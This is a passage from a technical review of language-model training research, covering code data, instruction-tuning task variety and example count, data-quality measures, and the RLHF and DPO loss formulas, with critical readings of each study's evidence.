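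The first two columns of results show the models before instruction tuning. All scores are accuracy except those for MBPP, which are BLEU scores. BLEU measures how much a program's text overlaps with a reference solution, not whether the program works.

| Test | Text only | Code in pretraining | Text only, then text instructions | Text only, then code in instructions | Code in both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
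| Logic | 36.4 | 40.9 | 36.4 | 40.9 | 40.9 |
| Chinese law exam | 27.0 | 28.7 | 25.2 | 26.1 | 27.1 |
| School science | 45.9 | 46.1 | 44.5 | 43.4 | 41.9 |
| Analogies | 32.2 | 36.1 | 30.5 | 28.7 | 27.2 |
| Matching code to questions | 47.0 | 50.5 | 45.2 | 48.2 | 52.5 |
| MBPP, BLEU | 0.5 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 5.6 | 24.9 |

Adding code to pretraining raised every score, while adding it to instruction tuning had mixed effects on the first four tests. Ma and colleagues conclude that code improves general reasoning mainly in pretraining. But the model with code trained on about 60% more tokens, so extra training on any data could explain such small gains. The logic scores are all multiples of 1/22, so the gain there is a single question.

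The advantage also disappeared after instruction tuning. The model with code in both pretraining and instruction tuning scored lower on science and analogies than the model with code only in instruction tuning. The comparison would have been cleaner if it had included a model with code in pretraining and only text in instruction tuning.

The programming gains are larger, but the coding instructions included the training sets of both programming tests, so some of the improvement comes from practice at the tested tasks. Code also made Chinese reading comprehension worse, which the paper's summary understates. On one test, code in pretraining lowered the F1 score from 15.3 to 8.7, and code in instruction tuning lowered it from 34.9 to 25.1.

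### Code compared with text in fine-tuning

Later researchers were more optimistic about code in fine-tuning. Xinlu Zhang and colleagues varied the share of coding examples across model families and sizes in *Unveiling the Impact of Coding Data Instruction Fine-Tuning on Large Language Models*. Other researchers cite their work as evidence that fine-tuning on code improves reasoning even on tasks unrelated to programming.

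In *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, Abdul Waheed, Zhen Wu and colleagues fine-tuned 14 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on 120,000 examples of code, ordinary text, or an equal mix of the two. They also tested each model without fine-tuning. Either code or the equal mix gave the best results in 64% of cases on language tasks and 86% on mathematics. Chance alone would give 50%, since these are two of the four options, so the result for mathematics is fairly convincing but the one for language is weak. Higher shares of code generally improved performance on most tasks, and mathematics was the most sensitive to the share.

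Twist, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Code Is Equal*, fine-tuned six instruction-tuned models on 8,087 examples of either code or ordinary conversation. On five reasoning tests, solutions to programming-contest problems gave average scores 1.1 to 5.3 points higher than conversation did, depending on the model. (These averages leave out GSM8K, where the reported scores suggest that the two groups of models answered different numbers of questions.)

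But Twist and colleagues do not report how the models scored before fine-tuning, so training on conversations may have lowered scores rather than training on code raising them. Mistral 7B scored 0% on an arithmetic test after training on conversations, probably because it had stopped giving its answers in the required format.

### Ten computational patterns

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Code Helps Different Tasks?*, asked whether some kinds of program help more than others. An AI system sorted about 36,000 Python solutions into ten groups by their main computational pattern, such as sorting, string parsing or dynamic programming (solving a problem by building on the answers to smaller ones). They fine-tuned six instruction-tuned models on 1,706 examples from each group separately, and on a balanced mixture of the same size. The table shows how the balanced mixture changed average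 scores, in percentage points:

| Model | Question answering | Mathematics and programming |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +2.9 | +2.0 |
| Qwen 3 4B | +2.3 | −2.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +2.2 | −1.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +1.5 | −1.4 |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.6 | −0.1 |

Question answering improved in every model, but mathematics and programming scores rose in some models and fell in others. Qwen 3 gained 1.4 points in mathematics and lost 6.5 in programming, while Gemma 2 lost 3.0 in mathematics and gained 0.5 in programming. Yu and colleagues averaged three training runs but ran no significance tests, so some of these differences may be noise.

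The experiments did not include a model fine-tuned on text without code. All 60 models trained on a single pattern improved in question answering, which suggests that the gain does not depend on which pattern is used and may not depend on code at all.

The best pattern seemed to depend on the model. On medium-difficulty MATH problems, simple implementation tasks raised Llama 3.1's score by 7.6 points and dynamic programming lowered it by 2.9. With Llama 3.2, implementation tasks lowered the score by 1.9 points and dynamic programming raised it by 1.9. But this test has only 105 questions, so each Llama 3.2 change amounts to about two questions.

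For each model, Yu and colleagues also combined the three patterns with the highest overall scores. Training on this combination beat training on a balanced mixture of the same size for only one of the six models.

Some apparent gains in mathematics came from the limit on answer length. In these larger runs, 16 of 30 fine-tuned models beat their starting model on GSM8K when answers were limited to 256 tokens, but only 6 did when the limit was 1,024. The longer limit raised the original Qwen 2.5 model's score from 76.3 to 91.1, so the 256-token limit had probably cut off many of its answers. Fine-tuning had made answers shorter on average, which helps under a tight limit even if the reasoning is no better.

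### Explicit structure

Any benefit from code may come from the way programs make the structure of a solution explicit, with loops, branches and named intermediate results. To test this, Waheed and colleagues altered the code in their training data and fine-tuned models on each version. Some edits removed meaning but kept the structure. For example, in a program that removes vowels from text, `if char not in vowels` becomes `if var_4 not in var_2`. The logic is the same, but the names no longer indicate what the program does. Other edits damaged the structure, such as deleting all spaces and line breaks. In Python, indentation marks which lines belong to a loop, so the result no longer runs.

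Structural edits lowered scores more than edits to meaning, especially in mathematics and programming. This is the most direct evidence that the structure of code matters, but Waheed and colleagues counted rewriting a program as pseudocode or a flowchart as a structural edit. Outside code generation, these versions often did as well as real code or better. Both keep the order of steps and the branches but drop the exact syntax, so the useful part may be an explicit outline of the algorithm, which need not be a working program.

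They also compared ten programming languages. Models trained on Python, PHP, JavaScript or TypeScript did worse at mathematics than models trained on languages such as Java, C or Rust, whose code usually spells out more detail. This fits the structural explanation, but the differences were small.

Twist and colleagues measured structure by cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a program. A program without branches has a complexity of 1, and each loop or simple condition adds 1, so a loop containing one "if" has a complexity of 3. They built two collections of programs. The first contains solutions of different complexity to the same contest problems, which separates how someone wrote a program from what it does. The second contains solutions to different problems, and harder problems tend to need more complex programs. They divided each collection into five levels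 of complexity and made a control set that mixed all five. They did the same for program length.

In 20 of 24 comparisons, or 83%, at least one complexity level gave a better average score than the mixed set. Twist and colleagues conclude that choosing a suitable range of complexity often works better than broad coverage. But each comparison is between the best of five datasets and a single control. If complexity made no difference, all six sets would be equally likely to come first, so we would expect one of the five levels to beat the mixed set by chance in five out of six comparisons, which is also 83%.

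The margins can also be small. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 averaged 42.5 across six tests with the best level of complexity in the first collection, compared with 42.2 with the mixed set. The best level also varied by model. The Qwen models did best at a complexity of about 10 in both collections, the Llama models often got worse as complexity rose, and Mistral did best with very simple or very complex code.

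Yu and colleagues' results are also evidence against a simple link between branching and reasoning. Training on their implementation tasks gave the best or joint-best question-answering average on four of six models, but only 57% of the programs in those tasks contained a condition, compared with 94% of the dynamic-programming examples.

### Step-by-step procedure

A related explanation is that code teaches models to work through a problem in steps. The method in *The Imitation Game* (2026) is based on this idea. It inserts print statements at important points in a correct program, runs the program, and turns the recorded values and decisions into written reasoning. The resulting text states what happens at each step, which readers of ordinary source code have to work out for themselves.

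The evidence that ordinary code teaches this skill is weak. When Ma and colleagues gave their two pretrained models written reasoning along with each question, the code model's lead grew from 0.1 to 1.5 points on science questions but shrank from 3.9 to 3.3 on analogies. The models also didn't have to produce the reasoning themselves.

Waheed and colleagues had an AI model rewrite programs as numbered steps in plain English. Models fine-tuned on these steps generally did worst, so a procedure in words did not replace code, at least in fine-tuning. However, the rewriting may have left out details.

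Yu and colleagues considered whether implementation tasks help models apply stated rules, such as a price that changes above a certain quantity. If they do, their advantage over other code should be largest on questions that require applying a rule. In a sample of ARC Challenge questions, the advantage was 0.3 points on such questions and 2.9 points on factual ones. The sample was small and came from one training run, but the difference is the opposite of what the explanation predicts.

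Rubin (2026), in *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code*, tested the reverse direction: whether practice at reasoning tasks improves programming. Rubin pretrained small models, with about 180 million parameters active per token, on 70% ordinary Python. The other 30% combined coding instructions with 12 kinds of synthetic task, such as predicting a short program's output, planning a route through a grid and applying logical rules. Every model then had the same fine-tuning on coding instructions. The table shows HumanEval pass@20 for different divisions of that 30%:

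| Share of synthetic tasks | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval pass@20 | 19.5 | 22.6 | 20.7 | 18.9 | 15.9 |

The mixture with a quarter synthetic tasks gave the best result, while synthetic tasks alone did slightly worse than pretraining on ordinary Python only (16.5). This suggests that reasoning practice can help programming if it does not replace too much of the material closer to the target task. But the gain from 19.5 to 22.6 is only five problems out of 164, and Rubin chose each model's best fine-tuning checkpoint by its test score. The coding instructions also came from the same dataset as the fine-tuning examples, which favors mixtures with many coding instructions.

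Rubin's experiment also shows a risk in choosing data by how quickly the loss falls. An automatic method shifted training toward the sources predicted to reduce loss the most in the near term, which cut coding instructions to less than 2% of the adjustable data. The resulting models scored 2.4 to 11.0 points lower than models trained on fixed mixtures.

### Text that explains code

Code may also help because it often comes with explanations, as Zhao and colleagues proposed, though their pretraining evidence for this is indirect.

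Waheed and colleagues, however, fine-tuned models on versions of their code that were hard to read or misleading, including some with false or absurd comments. These models often did as well as models trained on code with milder edits. Accurate explanations therefore do not seem necessary when a model that can already program is trained on a little more code. They could still matter in pretraining, where the model first has to learn what programs do.

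Explicit structure has the best support of the three explanations, mainly for mathematics and programming in models with up to 8 billion parameters. Step-by-step procedure is plausible but has little direct evidence. The explanation based on explanatory text still needs to be tested by comparing models pretrained with and without such text.

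## Instruction-tuning experiments: tasks, examples and quality

Besides choosing how to use code in instruction tuning, developers must decide how many kinds of task to include, how many examples to use and which examples to keep. The research on these choices seems contradictory. In 2022, the strongest results came from nearly 2,000 tasks and millions of examples. A year later, one team built a convincing chat assistant with only 1,000 examples. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the teams measured success.

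### What one example teaches

The translation example below comes from FLAN, a model that Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) describe in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*.

| Part | Text | Counts toward the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Please translate this sentence to French: "The dog runs." | No |
| Answer | Le chien court. | Yes |
| End of answer | A special marker | Yes |

The model reads the whole text, but training usually counts only its predictions of the answer. If the answer has n tokens, y₁ to yₙ, the loss is

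loss = −(1/n) × [log p(y₁ | prompt) + log p(y₂ | prompt, y₁) + … ]

If the answer and its end marker make four tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.9, the loss is 0.48. The prompt affects the predictions, but the model does not learn to write it. A long passage followed by a one-letter answer therefore takes a lot of computing to process but gives the model very little to learn from.

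### Number and variety of tasks

Wei and colleagues tested whether training a model on some tasks makes it better at others. They rewrote 62 existing datasets as instructions, with ten wordings for each, and grouped them into 12 types, such as translation and sentiment analysis. To test the model on one type, they trained a separate version without any datasets of that type. This largely rules out training on the tested task as an explanation for the gains.

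FLAN's base model had 137 billion parameters, and its instruction tuning used only about 250 million tokens. Tuning improved the model on most datasets, but on only three of the seven where the task was already phrased as finishing a sentence. When Wei and colleagues left out the instructions, or replaced them with the name of the dataset, the tuned models did much worse on new types of task. FLAN's gains therefore depended on learning to use instructions, not only on extra practice with language tasks.

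In another experiment, they trained on one to seven types of task and tested on three others. The average score rose with each added type except sentiment analysis, and it was still rising at seven. But they added the types in only one order, starting with those with the most datasets, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from variety and how much from particular tasks.

In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) applied the same idea to an 11-billion-parameter version of T5. They held out four types of task, including deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The tuned model, T0, beat its base model on every held-out dataset. Using several prompt wordings per dataset instead of one raised the median score on 8 of 11 datasets. Wei and colleagues had found almost no benefit from more wordings, possibly because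 theirs were less varied.

Chung, Hou and colleagues used far more tasks in *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* (2022), tuning Google's PaLM on 1,836. *Transformer models* (2023), a catalog of language models, reports an average improvement of 9.4%. Most of the improvement came from the first 282 tasks.

In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) trained five sizes of T5 on random subsets of 8 to 800 tasks, then on the whole collection. Every subset included the same eight tasks, so they could see whether adding others lowered scores on those eight. Those scores peaked at around 200 tasks and then fell slightly, with larger models peaking later and losing less. Scores on MMLU, which was not in the training data, kept rising up to the full collection for every size but the smallest.

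The rise on MMLU was roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of the number of tasks added about the same number of points. On such a curve, the first 282 tasks bring three-quarters of the gain from going from 1 task to 1,836. The two findings therefore agree. Each new task adds less from early on, but there is no clear point at which new tasks stop helping. Longpre and colleagues warn that adding more tasks may not help unless they are also varied and well made.

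### Size and instruction tuning

In Wei and colleagues' experiments, instruction tuning made models with 68 and 137 billion parameters better at new tasks but made those with 8 billion or fewer worse. They suggested that learning roughly 40 tasks might use up a small model's capacity. Later results make it unlikely that tuning harms small models in general. T0's recipe worked on a model with 3 billion parameters, and Chung and colleagues reported average gains of 9.4 to 15.5 points for PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters.

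Sanh and colleagues offered two other explanations for why their training helped smaller models: their prompts were more varied, and T5 was pretrained to fill in missing words. T5's pretraining cannot be the whole explanation, because the 8-billion-parameter PaLM also gained, even though it was pretrained to predict the next token. The particular tasks and prompts that Wei and colleagues used may have hurt their smaller models.

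Instruction tuning can also make a small model better than a much larger untuned one. T0 matched or beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets with a sixteenth of the parameters. FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, although Wei and colleagues used separate development questions to choose FLAN's best wording for each dataset. Neither comparison isolates the effect of tuning, because the base models also differ. T0's base model, T5, was pretrained on about 1.1 trillion tokens and GPT-3 on about 300 billion, so they differed much less in training compute than in size.

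One of T0's two losses to GPT-3, on HellaSwag, was largely due to the prompt format. T0's median score was 33.7% with instructions in the prompt and 57.9% without them, because the instructions made the simple task of continuing a passage look unfamiliar.

Longpre and colleagues provide better evidence that instruction tuning improves more than answer format. They fine-tuned T5 and its instruction-tuned version, Flan-T5, on one task at a time. Flan-T5 learned faster and reached higher accuracy, including on five tasks that had not been in its instruction tuning. Both models received the same training on each final task, so unfamiliarity with the answer format is unlikely to explain the difference. However, Flan-T5 had already trained on far more question-answering data of other kinds.

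### Reasoning examples, prompt format and task balance

Longpre and colleagues also tested a 3-billion-parameter model with one feature of the Flan recipe removed at a time. One feature, input inversion, turns a task around, for example by giving the model an answer and asking for the question. The reasoning column averages five tests in which the model writes out its steps.

| Training recipe | MMLU, zero-shot | MMLU, few-shot | Reasoning, zero-shot | Reasoning, few-shot |
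|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 50.3 | 52.4 | 35.8 | 34.1 |
| No chain-of-thought examples | 47.5 | 46.9 | 28.8 | 24.6 |
| No inverted tasks | 41.7 | 41.2 | 32.2 | 23.5 |
| No balancing of sources | 45.4 | 45.8 | 32.3 | 30.5 |
| No few-shot prompts | 47.3 | 38.7 | 38.9 | 28.6 |

The model got much worse at reasoning without chain-of-thought examples, in which the answer includes the reasoning. The effect was clearer in a second experiment, where Longpre and colleagues started with equal shares of six sources and left out one at a time. Leaving out the chain-of-thought data cut the reasoning score from 41.4 to 29.1, while leaving out any other source kept it between 38.6 and 43.4. Most of the other tasks have short answers, so a model trained only on them probably learns to answer immediately.

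Training with few-shot prompts helped mainly on few-shot tests, but it also raised zero-shot MMLU by 3 points. Without few-shot prompts, zero-shot scores were 3.1 points higher on reasoning and 1.4 points higher on BBH. These results, from Longpre and colleagues' own table, are exceptions to their claim that mixing zero-shot and few-shot prompts improves performance "in all settings".

The benefit of balancing the sources depends on what it is compared with. In the table, balancing adds 5 to 7 points on MMLU, but compared with equal shares, the chosen weights added only 0.8 points on MMLU and lowered the reasoning score by 1.3.

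With the full recipe, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 52.4 on few-shot MMLU, compared with 47.1 for OPT-IML-Max, an instruction-tuned model with 175 billion parameters. Both models were tuned on largely the same tasks. Longpre and colleagues suspect that Flan's more varied prompts explain much of the difference, but acknowledge that pretraining and architecture may also contribute.

### A thousand examples

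In 2023, attention turned from sets of language tasks to chat assistants. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. If it is right, a small number of good examples should be enough for the later training.

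Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples, or about 750,000 tokens. The examples included 400 popular answers from Stack Exchange, 200 articles from the how-to site wikiHow and 150 stories from Reddit. The researchers wrote another 200 themselves and took the last 50 from an existing collection of tasks. The prompts were varied, but the answers had a consistent style.

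Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with five others on 300 new requests. They judged LIMA's answer to be as good or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with text-davinci-003, which had been trained with RLHF. These three were built on different base models from LIMA's. The workers also tended to prefer LIMA to a version of the same LLaMA model tuned on 52,000 examples. This comparison is fairer because both models share a base, but the two sets of examples differed in quality as well as number.

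Zhou and colleagues also tested the effects of data quality and quantity on LLaMA models with 7 billion parameters, using ChatGPT to rate the models' answers from 1 to 6. Filtering Stack Exchange answers for quality and style improved the rating by half a point, but using 16 times as many filtered examples brought no improvement. The quantity test used data from only one website, so it does not show that a larger and more varied set would be useless.

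The strongest support for the hypothesis comes from a test on longer conversations. LIMA's 1,000 training examples were all single requests, and 45% of the model's replies in longer conversations were rated excellent. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 example conversations to the training data, the share rose to 76%. Thirty conversations are far too few to teach the knowledge and language skills that a good conversation needs, so the model must already have had most of that knowledge and skill. But this test, like the others, relied on judgements of open-ended answers and did not measure whether the model had become better at mathematics or more accurate about facts.

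### Style and accuracy

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters to imitate ChatGPT, using conversations that people had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, and rated around 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

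But the imitation models did no better than their base models on MMLU, HumanEval's programming tasks or Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, and some did worse. Starting with a larger base model helped, but adding more imitation data did not. The imitation models had learned to write confident, well-organized answers, and the workers had often missed the factual errors in them.

These results support the superficial alignment hypothesis for broad chat data, but in a narrower experiment in the same paper, fine-tuning changed more than the models' style. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers like those in Natural Questions. Models trained on them improved greatly on the real test and came close to ChatGPT's accuracy. The training may have given them practice at the test task, an effect the benchmark audits measured. It could also have helped them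 recall facts from pretraining or taught them some new ones.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested the hypothesis on tasks with definite answers. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 or more examples of mathematics, coding, instruction-following or questions that take several steps. Scores kept rising with the number of examples D, roughly as

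score ∝ D^(1/b)

where b differs between models and tasks. If b were 5, an invented value, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by about 1.6. The formula can only hold over a limited range, since no score can exceed 100% and a base model does not score zero. But it shows that performance on these tasks had not levelled off after 1,000 examples.

Another comparison shows how misleading judged answers can be. Raghavendra and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 problems from GSM8K's training set, then gave both the GSM8K test:

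| Model | Correct answers | Answers preferred by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on LIMA's examples | 14.7% | 84.4% |
| Trained on GSM8K problems | 46.5% | 0.2% |

GPT-4o strongly preferred the chat-style answers, even though most of them were wrong. On the multi-step questions, it preferred the more accurate model. The 32-point lead in correct answers does not measure general mathematical ability, because only one of the models had been trained on the same kind of problem.

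To separate style from reasoning, the researchers used GPT-4o to classify the errors in wrong answers from models trained on 100 examples, 1,000 examples or the whole training set. Formatting errors fell sharply with the first 100 examples and then changed little, while reasoning errors kept falling. They also report that the total number of mistakes followed reasoning errors more closely than formatting errors (r² of 0.98 against 0.93 for mathematics). Both values are high and come from only a few models, so the different shapes of the two error curves are better evidence than the difference in r².

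The results of LIMA and of Raghavendra and colleagues are therefore compatible. A model can learn a chat assistant's style from a few hundred examples, and a judge who mostly notices style will see no improvement after that. Learning to solve problems correctly takes more examples, and only tests of correctness show those gains.

Fine-tuning may improve accuracy through elicitation, which means getting a model to do reliably what it could already do sometimes, rather than by creating a new ability. In one of Raghavendra and colleagues' own experiments, the base Llama 3 8B correctly answered 8% of direct questions about 100 news events from after its stated knowledge cutoff. After training on multi-step questions that contained none of these events, it answered 32% correctly. The training supplied no new facts about the events, so the model must have made better use of what it knew, or guessed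 better.

### Small and large reasoning sets

In early 2025, two teams found that about 1,000 examples could also greatly improve scores in competition mathematics. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,000 questions and had Google's Gemini write out its reasoning for each. They selected 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well formatted, then fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct on them. Training took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors. The table compares the resulting model with others of the same size trained on written reasoning.

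| Model | Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Instruct | not disclosed | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | 43.3 | 82.4 | 56.8 |
| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 | 63.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 distillation | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

(Muennighoff and colleagues also raised s1's AIME score to 56.7 by forcing the model to continue reasoning when it tried to stop. That gain came from extra computing at test time, not from training.)

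Quality clearly mattered, since training on 1,000 randomly chosen examples gave an AIME score of only 36.7. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3, one more correct answer out of 30 than training on the selected 1,000. But the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from −13 to +20 points, so the extra data may have a large benefit that this test didn't detect. The team also had to collect and answer all 59,000 questions before it could pick the best 1,000.

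The model trained on 800,000 examples scored more than 20 points higher than s1 on AIME, but not only because it had more examples. It was trained on reasoning from DeepSeek R1, a stronger model than the Gemini version used for s1. Muennighoff and colleagues later improved s1 by using R1's reasoning too. Sky-T1 and Bespoke-32B were trained on the same number of examples but differed by 20 points, which also suggests that the source of the reasoning matters.

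Only 54% of the 1,000 answers in s1's training data were correct, according to the team's automatic grader. The model most likely learned to work at length and check its steps, rather than learning correct answers. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the model had already gained the ability to reason in pretraining and that the examples activated that ability. Yang (2026), one of the s1 team, returns to this explanation in the thesis *Continually Self-Improving AI*.

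Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, generalized the explanation into the hypothesis that small sets are enough if the base model already has the necessary knowledge and the examples show it how to use it. They chose 817 problems from a pool of tens of millions, keeping those that even strong reasoning models often failed. Their model scored 57.1% on AIME and 94.8% on MATH.

They contrast these scores with 6.5% and 59.2% for earlier fine-tuned models that used about 100 times as many examples. That comparison is weak evidence of how many examples a model needs. The starting model was again the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct, which Muennighoff and colleagues report scored 26.7% on AIME. The larger dataset therefore seems to have made the model worse, perhaps because the solutions in that dataset were much shorter.

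A better test of the hypothesis is to keep the examples and change the base model. When Ye and colleagues trained the older Qwen 1.5 on the same LIMO examples, it did far worse than Qwen 2.5 of the same size. This fits their explanation, since developers had greatly increased the amount of mathematics in pretraining. By LIMO's figures, the mathematical text used to train Llama 3 exceeded all the text used to train Llama 2. But Qwen 2.5 differs from Qwen 1.5 in other ways too, including its own instruction tuning, which may have contained many worked solutions.

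Larger datasets still help. For *OpenThoughts* (2025), Guha, Marten and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments on reasoning data and built a dataset of 1.2 million examples. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model kept improving as they added examples. Removing answers that failed a correctness check brought no significant gain, which is consistent with s1, whose data contained many wrong answers.

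*What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) reviews research after LIMA and concludes that much of the difference between base and tuned models lies in a narrow set of stylistic tokens, but that the difference in reasoning may be less superficial. The reasoning experiments suggest that improvement comes in two stages. First, a small set of examples can get a well-prepared model to reason at length, which brings a large, sudden gain. Further examples then make its reasoning succeed more often, and a smaller or less prepared model probably needs more of them.

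### Mixing datasets

A general assistant needs many skills, and data that improves one may do nothing for another. In *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), Wang, Ivison and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA models on 12 public instruction datasets and found that no single dataset or combination gave the best results on every test. They named their own mixture Tülu. For its 2024 successor, Tülu 3, the developers looked for data that improved each skill separately, then combined it into a set of about 940,000 examples before starting preference training.

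The best data also depends on the model. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned more than 1,000 models, using many combinations of base model and dataset. Some datasets helped with the same tasks in every model, while the effects of others varied widely. The probability the base model assigned to the training text often predicted the gain better than the text's similarity to the test did. This is some evidence for elicitation, because a model can learn more easily from text close to what it might already write.

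Developers increasingly have language models write the training examples. In *DS²-Instruct*, Xu, Samia and Liu (2026) give a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model only a description of a task. The model lists relevant concepts, writes questions about them at six levels of difficulty, from recall to creative work, and answers each question several times. The method discards questions whose answers disagree too much. Training on 6,000 of the resulting examples per subject improved smaller models on seven benchmarks. But the task description includes the benchmark's format, so some of the improvement may come from practice at the test task.

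### Predicting which examples are useful

Researchers often attribute good results to "high-quality" data without saying what quality means. Two studies from 2026 tested measurable definitions.

In *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026) compared four properties of an example: its length, the ratio of answer length to prompt length, how unusual the words in the answer are, and how similar the answer is in meaning to the prompt. For each property, they sorted the examples in a dataset from low to high, divided them into three groups with equal numbers of tokens, and trained a separate model on each group. With two base models and two datasets, this took 48 runs.

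The ratio of answer to prompt was the most reliable predictor of performance. Models trained on high-ratio examples predicted unseen answers best in every combination of model and dataset. Similarity in meaning between prompt and answer also seemed to help in Natural Instructions, but in FLAN the group with medium similarity did best. Necula and colleagues noticed that this group contained about half of FLAN's high-ratio examples, and its advantage disappeared when they removed the high-ratio examples. Removing the examples with the most similar prompts and answers hardly changed the results for the ratio.

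This result may reflect the quantity of answer tokens more than the quality of the examples. The groups had the same total number of tokens, but the strongest training signal comes from the answers, and the high-ratio group had more answer tokens to learn from. A million tokens of examples include about 91,000 answer tokens if answers are a tenth as long as prompts, and 500,000 if the two are equally long.

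The effect on the quality of the models' own answers is also uncertain, because scores from a language-model judge overlapped heavily between the groups and each run used only one random seed. Better prediction does not necessarily mean better answers. While training LIMA, Zhou and colleagues found that its answers improved even as it became worse at predicting unseen Stack Exchange answers.

Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, instead measured how much an example helps a model with related ones. They start with a measure of difficulty,

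difficulty = PPL(answer given the prompt) / PPL(answer alone)

where PPL is perplexity, the exponential of the loss. A low value means that the prompt makes the answer much easier to predict. To score a candidate example, they find related but varied examples and measure their difficulty with and without the candidate in the prompt. If a related example's difficulty falls from 0.8 to 0.7, the candidate earns 0.1. The final score is an average that gives more weight to less similar examples, so a candidate scores best if it helps with more than near copies of itself.

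Han and Huang used this method to choose 10% of each of two instruction datasets, Alpaca-GPT4 and WizardLM. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B did better on most benchmarks when trained on the chosen tenth than on the full set. But so did models trained on tenths chosen by four other methods, and the differences between methods were often small. The main comparison does not include a randomly chosen tenth or the untuned base models. Training on less data may therefore have helped regardless of which examples were chosen, for instance by changing the base model less.

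Choosing the hardest examples does not appear to be a good substitute for choosing the most useful ones. Han and Huang state in their abstract that an example's difficulty is negatively correlated with its usefulness to others, but they report positive correlations of 0.39 for Alpaca-GPT4 and 0.26 for WizardLM. Even so, the hardest tenth of Alpaca-GPT4 contained only 10.1% of the most useful tenth, about what random selection would give.

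The value of the discarded examples also depended on the dataset. With Llama 3.1 8B, using only the selected tenth of Alpaca-GPT4 raised the GSM8K score from 47.5 to 55.2. With WizardLM, whose developers rewrote simple requests into harder ones with several steps, the full dataset scored higher than the selected tenth, at 55.4 compared with 52.8. Mistral 7B showed the same pattern.

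## Before-and-after comparisons of training on human preferences

Developers follow instruction tuning with preference training partly because people can often judge an answer more easily than write one. Researchers measure what this step adds by testing the same model before and after it. This is more informative than comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003, because their training data may also have differed.

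### From comparisons to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a family of models based on GPT-3, with the help of about 40 contractors. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on good answers to about 13,000 prompts. For each of another 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked four to nine answers. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer.

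A reward model then learns to predict these choices. For each pair, its loss is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here x is the prompt, y_w the preferred answer, y_l the rejected one, and r the score that the reward model gives an answer. The S-shaped function σ turns the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that people prefer the first to the second. This is the Bradley-Terry model, in which that probability depends only on the difference in scores. If one answer scores 1 point higher than the other, the model gives it a 73% chance of being preferred. The loss is 0.31 if people preferred the higher-scoring answer and 1.31 if they preferred the other. Training adjusts the scores to make the average loss small. The reward model cannot predict every choice, because the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

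In the last step, the language model answers about 31,000 prompts that need no human labels, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to maximize the average of

r(x, y) − β × log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to its answer y, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives to the same answer. The second term penalizes the model for favoring answers that the starting model would rarely have given, and β sets the strength of this penalty. Without it, the model could drift towards odd answers that the reward model scores too highly. The usual algorithm for this step is proximal policy optimization (PPO).

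DPO skips the reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the derivation, which starts from the exact solution to the objective above:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for r and putting the result into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the language model itself:

DPO loss = −log σ(β log[π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)])

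Z(x) cancels because both answers have the same prompt. Training on this loss makes preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones, without generating new answers.

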